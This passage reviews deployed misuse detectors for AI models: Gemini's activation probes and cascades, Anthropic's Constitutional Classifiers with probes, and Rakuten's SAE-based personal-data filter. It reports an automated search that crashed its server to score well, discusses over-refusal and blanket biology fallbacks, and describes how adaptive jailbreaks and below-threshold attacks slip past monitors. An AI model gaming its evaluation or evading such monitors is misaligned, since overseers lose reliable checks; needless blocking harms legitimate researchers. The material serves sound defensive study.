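| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
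| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detection prompt | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe did only slightly better. In one passage, Kramár and colleagues attribute the attention probe's trouble with long prompts to too many false alarms, but in their results it raised none on long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged more than four-fifths of the long harmless prompts, which would make it useless for anyone who works with large codebases.

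The selected probe avoided both failures, but the evidence is weaker than the precision of the published miss rates suggests. Those rates are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks, of which the probe missed seven. The long prompts are also artificial and simple, each a block of public code with a request attached. The probe might perform differently on a conversation that has gone on for weeks.

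Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. For a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The researchers could not fit a whole dataset of such prompts into their processors' memory, so they had to build a system that moved the data in and out during training. A better pooling rule achieved nearly the same result using short prompts alone.

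The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. Its training data included only 41 examples of such attacks. The probe flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash (6.71% compared with 14.09%) but more ordinary short prompts (0.7% compared with 0.3%).

The claim that probes match much more expensive language models is based on the last column of the table, which depends heavily on the weights. The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the rolling-means probe had a lower weighted error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%), but it missed 39% of multi-turn attacks. The researchers thought such miss rates were far too high and raised the weight to 5, which gave both Pro and Flash a lower weighted error than the probe. They published both sets of results. One sentence in the paper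 still states that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but that variant has an error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro.

The published totals also don't follow from the stated weights. They match the nine individual error rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the weighted error would be a little over 4% for both the selected probe and Pro, and about 3.1% for Flash. The main finding would still hold, since the probe would remain close to Pro and far ahead of the linear probe, but the gap between the probe and Flash would be wider.

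The top three probe designs performed so similarly that chance could easily have changed their order. Because a probe's training starts from random values, the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation data. The choice of design affected the error far more than this selection did. For the middle-ranked version of each design, the weighted error was 6.4% for the linear mean probe and 2.5% for the best design. Picking the best of 100 versions typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points.

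The new designs help with inputs much longer than those they were trained on, but they are no better in general. When Kramár and colleagues tested them on public classification tasks with the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, where the test data resembled the training data, ordinary attention pooling did as well as any other method.

### Searching for probe designs automatically

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to search for better probe designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. Starting from a simple attention probe, AlphaEvolve produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

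The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. Early on, it found a version of MultiMax without being given one. The final design uses both the highest and lowest values across the prompt, with learned gates that weight each signal. Its weighted error was 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe.

That comparison slightly favors AlphaEvolve, because it received feedback on some long prompts, while the other designs trained on short prompts were tested on long ones only in the final evaluation. The researchers doubted that this feedback had distorted the result much, because they retrained the winning design on the same data as the others and it also did well on Gemma 2 9B.

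An automatic search will exploit any weakness in its test. The researchers believe a large early improvement came partly from random starting values that happened to suit the scoring formula. When they used AlphaEvolve to write attack prompts for testing the detectors, it sometimes crashed the server, because the test counted a missing answer as a success. They fixed this by counting missing answers as failures. They recommend automatic search for safety problems that can be expressed as a number to optimise, but warn that building a reliable test takes considerable work.

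### The two-threshold cascade

A probe is most useful when its score is extreme, so Kramár and colleagues combined it with a language model that handles only the doubtful cases. Their cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if f ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless
- if τ₁ < f < τ₂, ask the language model
- if f ≥ τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack

With thresholds of −1 and 3, for example, the probe alone would classify prompts that score −4 or 5, while a prompt that scores 0.5 would go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe can therefore flag an attack without a check by Gemini, which saves money but leaves the probe's errors on prompts with extreme scores uncorrected.

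One way to find good thresholds is to start by sending every prompt to the language model, then gradually let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores instead. Each step gives the probe more prompts from whichever end adds the least error per language model call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The best cascade is the one with the lowest total error.

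This cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, and that the probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers ignored the cost of Pro's additional reasoning.

The savings are probably real, but the exact figure is doubtful. A chart in the paper shows the best cascade sending 8% of prompts to Flash, while an appendix gives about 3%. If those prompts cost as much as the average prompt, the cascade would have to send only 2% to Flash to cut the cost to one-fiftieth. The figures could be consistent if the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than the others, but the researchers do not say so. Even at 8%, the cascade would save more than 90% of the cost.

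It is less certain that the cascade is also more accurate. The error bars are wide, and the researchers warn against reading much into the order of the methods because most of the intervals overlap. The intervals also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result would change if someone trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's shows how much the result depends on the size of the test set. Neither accounts for possible differences between real traffic and the test prompts. The strongest argument for the cascade is therefore its cost. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its Claude system, which also uses a cascade, but Google has not published equivalent figures for Gemini.

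### Adaptive attackers and later Gemini models

None of these designs solves the problem of an attacker who adapts to the defence. On requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised, the selected probe missed 42.46%, Flash missed 20.65% and Pro itself missed 33.87%. To rule out disguises that had simply made a request harmless, the researchers counted a disguise as successful only if the resulting answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

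Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite other research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Flash's high miss rate shows that the weakness is not limited to probes. A probe can stop careless misuse and make deliberate misuse take more work, but a developer also needs defences that do not depend on judging a single prompt correctly, such as action against accounts with repeated violations. The probes in the paper are also applied only to the user's input. The researchers left monitoring Gemini's answers to future work, although an answer may reveal a harmful purpose that the request concealed.

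Better screening became more important as the models improved. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the probe paper, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and released it with additional safeguards as a precaution. It described these in general terms as fine-tuning, "query filters" and input filtering, so the filters could have been probes or text classifiers.

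According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' published documents, the next model was also past the alert threshold but below the critical level, with safeguards still active. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on safeguards that act while the model is running and on monitoring and enforcement against accounts after launch. These headings are consistent with a system with several layers, but they do not show whether any layer is a probe.

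Google also restricted access to Argon, at first releasing it only to trusted cybersecurity defenders because of its ability to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Restricting access works even against people who know how to get past a detector, but Google planned to open the model to paying customers soon afterwards. Google would then again have to distinguish attackers from defenders by their requests.

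## Claude: probes in the classifiers that block weapons-related answers

Anthropic built a probe to guard against answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a different danger from the one Google's probes address. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

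Anthropic's first dedicated defence, in 2025, was Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of text classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled category under the treaty against chemical weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from these rules. It reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that a public contest to break them produced one universal jailbreak.

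*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026), which describes the successor to this protection, reports that the original added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 of them, most by mistake because harmful requests are so rare.

### Reading the question and the answer together

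The first system's two classifiers also worked separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own but was dangerous next to the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches while Claude writes it. The classifier stores its work on the earlier text so that it doesn't have to start again with each batch. It needed no special training, because the researchers used their existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it both sides of the conversation.

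To measure robustness, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that worked on eight weapons-related questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Language models graded the answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

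That is less than half the rate, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and by the testers' estimates they took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

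Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggested that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

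The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a model the size of Haiku now read the answers instead of a smaller one. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade, in which a classifier about a third as large screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The newer model and a more efficient way of running it accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

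The small classifier now accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it still processed everything. A probe could do the same screening with activations that Claude computes anyway.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The probe is linear. For each token t, it takes the activations from all of Claude's layers, joined into one vector x_t, and computes a score z_t = w·x_t + b, where a positive score suggests harm.

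Such a probe has to classify an answer at every token, before the rest is written, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, so the label wrongly marks those beginnings as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. The first was to average the scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (1/16) · Σ_j z_j, with j running from t − 15 to t

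Like the rolling means in the Gemini probes, this stops a single freak token from condemning a harmless answer.

The second change was to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In ordinary training, every token has an equal share in it. Here, tokens that look more harmful to the probe count for more:

loss = Σ_t u_t · ℓ_t, where u_t = e^(z̄_t) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s)

The error ℓ_t at each token is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "harmless", with p = sigmoid(z̄_t).

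For example, two answers about a household chemical might open with the same harmless paragraph on storage, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions and is labelled "harmful". The shared paragraph then appears once with each label, so a probe trained with equal weights would at best be undecided about it (p = 0.5), even though the text is harmless.

Suppose the probe gives the opening of the harmful exchange a score of −4 and the dangerous instructions a score of +4, and, for simplicity, that each part is a single position. The opening has an error of 4.02 because the probe scores it as harmless but the exchange is labelled harmful. The instructions have an error of 0.02. An equal average gives a loss of 2.02, which training would reduce by raising the opening's score. With the new weights, the opening counts for only 0.03% of the total weight and the loss is about 0.02, so training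 leaves the opening's correct score unchanged.

A probe that scores everything as harmless still has a high loss on harmful exchanges. If both parts of the harmful exchange score −4, they have equal weights and the loss is 4.02. The loss is also high for false alarms. If the second part of the harmless answer wrongly scores +4, it receives nearly all the weight, and the loss is again about 4.02, instead of the 2.02 that equal weights would give. This heavy penalty for false alarms suits a detector that runs during the answer, because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

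In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

### How well the probe detected jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, none by people whose attempts had been used as training data. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5.

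Both training changes helped, and the combination worked best. Performance fell when the researchers used fewer layers, and when they averaged over far fewer or far more than 16 tokens. They also tried training on the highest score reached so far in the answer, which resembles how the probe works in use. This version did worse. With this method, only the highest-scoring position affects the weights, which can make training difficult.

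The results have practical limits. The researchers used a fixed set of attacks aimed at earlier defences. They also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test is little guide to the very long inputs that defeated simple probes on Gemini. They mention in a single sentence that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. These false alarms would affect chemists and biologists, whose legitimate work is closest to what the system blocks, and a low average false-alarm rate across all conversations could hide the problem.

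### The final rule and what it cost

In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange while Claude is answering. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic does not publish the threshold, so this example assumes the system blocks an answer when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the answer continues. If the classifier is less sure that the exchange is harmless and gives −1, the result is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65 and the system blocks the answer.

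The probe therefore contributes to the final decision as well as selecting which cases to pass on. It improves that decision because it makes different mistakes from a text classifier. In the tests on Sonnet 4, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, while pairing two text classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.

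In Google's cascade for Gemini, a very high probe score was enough on its own to classify a prompt as harmful. Anthropic's probe can't block anything by itself, which protects users from its false alarms. But attacks that score below the probe's threshold never reach the text classifier, so nothing later in the cascade can catch them.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, with the cost of the old pair of classifiers set to 100:

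| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is the strongest result in the table. The final system cost about an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe, and less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

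### Results of the adversarial testing

The last figure in the vulnerability column comes from an estimated 1,736 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

One discovered vulnerability is too few to show that the new system is more robust than the earlier cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unsurprising. At the rate of the original pair of classifiers, the average would be 3.7, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, but one person may submit thousands of variations on the same idea. The evidence does support the claim that the new system held up about as well as the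 earlier ones, and perhaps better, while using far less compute.

The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two the researchers replaced four of the eight questions. They gave testers practice questions with grading criteria and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand. However, the researchers do not mention telling the testers about the probe, so the tests may not show how the system would fare against someone trying to mislead it.

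People who can try again after each refusal are a much better test than a fixed collection of old attacks. In a 2025 Anthropic study, a detector that added only one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier, but Anthropic warned that such results needed testing by attackers who adapt. That warning proved sound for the cascade of text classifiers, where paid testers found no attack that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

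Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a setup error keeps the conversation from reaching it, so they recommend testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

### Refusal rates and the shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. During this deployment, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it, so the probe would have raised too many false alarms to be used alone.

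Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.05% a refusal rate, but the system did not refuse any queries during this test. The paper defines the figure as the flagged share of all queries, while Anthropic's public summary describes it as the rate for harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues also write that the system "is used to guard" Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may have switched it on for users at some point, but the paper gives no date, and the measurements do not depend on it.

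The paper gives two refusal rates for what looks like the same older system. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, by Sharma and colleagues. The 0.073% in the table belongs to a later version of the same two-classifier design, which Cunningham and colleagues built themselves for the comparison. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and according to a chart caption, the traffic figures come from the first week after deployment. They do not explain the gap between the two rates. Differences in the classifiers, thresholds and traffic could all contribute, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much each did.

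The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The two text-only systems that followed the original pair had lower refusal rates than the system with the probe, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The system needed much less compute with the probe, but there is no sign in these figures that the probe reduced refusals.

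### Probes against cyberattacks in later Claude models

The December test concerned weapons, but the clearest evidence that Anthropic used probes on live traffic after January 2026 concerns cyberattacks. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic began deploying probes that monitor the model's internal activity as it answers and flag possible misuse, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*. Machine Herald (2026) reported six new cybersecurity probes. Both accounts are second-hand and don't include how often a flag led to a block.

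Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) is much more definite. It describes probe classifiers, similar to those in the Constitutional Classifiers work, that monitor three categories of use: prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where Anthropic expects hardly any innocent requests; high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw); and ordinary dual use, such as looking for flaws, where most requests are innocent.

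Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, and it chose not to block anything the probes flagged. This use falls between a shadow deployment and a live one, because the probes ran on real traffic without changing the answers, but Anthropic wanted the monitoring so it could respond quickly to misuse. For generally available models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use.

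Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes Opus 4.7 as the first model on which Anthropic tried new safeguards before a wider release of models as capable as Mythos. The safeguards automatically detect and block prohibited and high-risk requests. Anthropic later used similar protections for Claude Sonnet 5 and compared them with those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The timing and the request categories fit the plan for probes that Anthropic had announced with Mythos Preview, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the safeguards used probes to detect requests.

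NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, gives a more specific account of Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. It describes a two-stage system for cyber requests in which a probe screens the activations on all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier. The system has the same basic architecture as the one tested in December, but it now actually blocks requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 confirms that the cyber safeguards match those of another model, Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user. If the two models share the same machinery as well as the same list of blocked requests, Fable 5 has a probe too.

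The later evidence is less specific for chemical and biological weapons, the subject of the original research. Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections on Opus 5, which could mean a probe, a text classifier or a cascade of both. The system card for Mythos Preview implies that probes had become part of the Constitutional Classifiers, but it does not establish which later models used them against weapons requests.

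### What detects requests that go to another model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or a later model, a less capable Claude model often answers instead. At launch, Fable 5 handed flagged requests on biology and cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, can also pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

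Automated classifiers make this decision on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists four kinds for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, covering cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic also considers how much it trusts the account. A probe would cover files and search results because the model has to process them anyway, but a text classifier can read them too.

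If NeuralTrust describes the cyber cascade correctly, a probe is the first detector for Opus 5's cyber fallbacks. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the detectors "smaller, automated AI systems". This suggests that text classifiers make the decision, although a probe could still do the first screening.

Fallback means a false alarm does less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. This allowed Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Recognising that a request concerns biology is much easier than recognising that it is dangerous, so the detector does not have to make fine distinctions. However, people who wanted to understand a laboratory result or a symptom also got the weaker model.

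In August, Anthropic narrowed what the classifier targets. It rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design that professional researchers need to ask. The improvement came from better rules and examples, which a detector needs whether it uses text or activations.

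The cyber safeguards also block some requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. This margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so the safeguards blocked a large share of low-risk security work. The margin for Opus 5 appears to be much narrower. The commentator thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of FrontierBench tasks that set off the classifiers had fallen from 42% to 5%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, that model's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic reports these changes relative to earlier models or versions, so they cannot be compared with the 0.05% of all queries that the probe system flagged in December 2025.

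## Rakuten: detecting personal data with sparse autoencoder features

Customers of Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, sometimes type their names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses into messages to its AI agents. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before sending the messages to the outside companies whose models it uses. These customers have no reason to evade a detector, unlike the attackers Google and Anthropic worry about.

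According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Rakuten deployed SAE probes, which take the scores of SAE features as input. Staff of both companies wrote the report, so the evidence comes from the seller and its customer. They found that SAE probes worked better than probes on raw activations, contrary to most other research.

The detector had to check every message, so it couldn't use much compute. A missed phone number was worse than a false alarm. The detector had to work in English and Japanese, and to label individual tokens so that Rakuten could delete a phone number and keep the rest of the message. The hardest condition was that Goodfire could not train on customers' real personal data, so it used synthetic messages written by a language model, hoping the detector would also work on real ones.

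### Probing a side model

The probes use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Goodfire calls a "sidecar", rather than from the model that answers the customer. The sidecar processes a copy of each message only for detection. The whole system is therefore close to a text classifier that uses activations only in its last step.

Because the probes read a separate model, Rakuten can change the model behind its agents without retraining them, and it can use models whose providers give no access to activations. But Rakuten has to run this extra model, whereas the Gemini and Claude probes save computation mainly by not needing one. At two operations per parameter, Llama needs about 16 billion operations per token. The SAE's encoder adds about 268 million, less than 2% of that. Nothing after layer 12 affects the result, so the system could skip the later layers.

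The side model also takes time. If personal data must not reach an outside provider, the detector has to finish before the message leaves Rakuten, although Goodfire describes the side model as running in parallel with the main model. The probe itself adds no real delay, as Mark Bissell of Goodfire said in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, but running the model it reads does.

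### From a message to a label for each token

Goodfire trained an SAE on English and Japanese web text, using activations from the end of layer 12. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight times the 4,096 dimensions of each activation. The detector uses only the SAE's encoder.

The system splits a message into chunks of at most 128 tokens. In Goodfire's tests, neighbouring chunks overlapped by 32 tokens, so a 300-token message would be split into tokens 1–128, 97–224 and 193–300. An address at tokens 120–135 is cut off in the first chunk but complete in the second. Short chunks also help because activations tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can cause a probe to make errors.

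The feature scores for each token then go to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain feature scores above 1.5, and its result counts as a vote for a label. The possible labels are personal name, address, phone number, email address and none.

Suppose a customer writes: "Is the branch in Mori Tower open? I'm Kenji Mori, 090-0000-1234." With invented features and scores, and a forest of 100 trees, part of the result might look like this:

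| Token | "Surname" feature | "Place name" feature | "Phone digits" feature | Winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mori, after "branch in" | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0 | none (83) |
| Mori, after "I'm Kenji" | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | personal name (94) |
| 1234 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | phone number (97) |

The word "Mori" gets two different labels because Llama's activation for it depends on the preceding words. Adjacent tokens with the same label form one item, so Rakuten's software can replace each personal item with a placeholder and pass on "Is the branch in Mori Tower open? I'm [name], [phone number]." Labeling every token separately also avoids having to combine scores across a long text, which was a major difficulty for the Gemini probes.

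However, Llama reads from left to right, so if the message began with "Mori Tower", the system would have to label "Mori" before Llama had processed "Tower". The way Japanese text splits into tokens was a more basic difficulty, and Bissell told Latent Space that it had caused many bugs.

### Results on synthetic and real messages

The most important measure for Rakuten is recall, the share of real personal data that the detector finds. It equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data, and F1 combines the two:

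F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If messages contain 100 personal items and a detector flags 120, of which 90 are correct, its recall is 90%, its precision is 75%, and its F1 is about 82%. F1 gives missed items and false alarms equal weight, which does not suit this task. A detector with an F1 of 96% could have a recall of 93% and a precision of 99.2%, and miss seven items in every hundred, or it could have those two figures reversed and miss fewer than one.

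Goodfire scored whole items, such as a complete address, in two ways. An exact match requires the correct start and end. A partial match requires the detector to mark at least half of the item's tokens as personal data of any kind. A detector that marked only the first six of an address's eight tokens would pass the partial test, but the last two, perhaps the house number, would still reach the provider.

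Goodfire tested the probes on synthetic messages like those in the training data, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer to Rakuten's real traffic, and on real messages. It compared SAE probes with probes on raw activations, and tried attention probes on both kinds of input. The SAE probes had the highest recall, and their recall fell much less on real messages than that of the raw-activation probes. Goodfire used the best classifier for each kind of input, which was a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, for raw activations. It also reported results for a random forest on raw activations, so the choice of classifier is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

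In the report, the SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 51% when prompted to find the personal data. Goodfire concludes that a model's activations can hold information that is hard to extract by prompting. But the probe was trained on labelled examples and the prompted model had only instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that SAE features, or even probes, are needed.

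A better comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the same task. DeBERTa did as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Rakuten could therefore have detected personal data as well or better with a conventional text classifier. DeBERTa also uses the text on both sides of a word, which may help it classify a word like "Mori" at the start of a sentence.

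Goodfire compared the probe's cost with that of large models prompted to do the same job at similar accuracy. The probe cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's customer page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the range as 15 to 500 times cheaper. The lower end matters more, since a company that wants to find phone numbers cheaply would be unlikely to start with Opus. The saving comes from using a small model and would be about the same without the SAE.

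Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running the side model can add more probes at almost no cost and without affecting existing ones. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it applies equally to probes on raw activations. The benefit specific to SAEs is that people can inspect the features a detector relies on. Goodfire says the features in this detector were very interpretable but left those results out of its report.

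Companies also have more ready-made alternatives than they did in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels personal data in text, with only 50 million active parameters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, it performs worse on languages other than English and on non-Latin scripts, so Rakuten would probably have to fine-tune it for Japanese.

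### Evidence against SAE features as detector inputs

An SAE's encoder computes its scores from the activation, so it can make some of the information about the message easier to use but cannot add any. The researchers hoped that a probe using a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Rakuten's detector. For each task, they took the activation at the last token, selected the 16 or 128 features whose average scores differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those features. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations.

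With several SAEs and many tasks, an SAE probe will always do best on some task by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a developer who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. With SAE probes among the options, this developer picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without them. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when up to half of the labels were wrong.

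On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than a simple probe on raw activations. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". In English, a single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, and the AUC fell to 0.64.

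Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. Probes on SAE features at the last token beat the raw-activation methods on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the raw-activation methods still used only the last token. When the researchers also compared the SAE probes with attention probes, which use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

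In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included jailbreaks the probes had not seen. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on about 20 SAE features also did well on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap for probes on a single feature.

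The researchers then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar test data, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. The gap grew to 0.048 on the new prompts, evidently because the SAE had discarded information useful to the probe.

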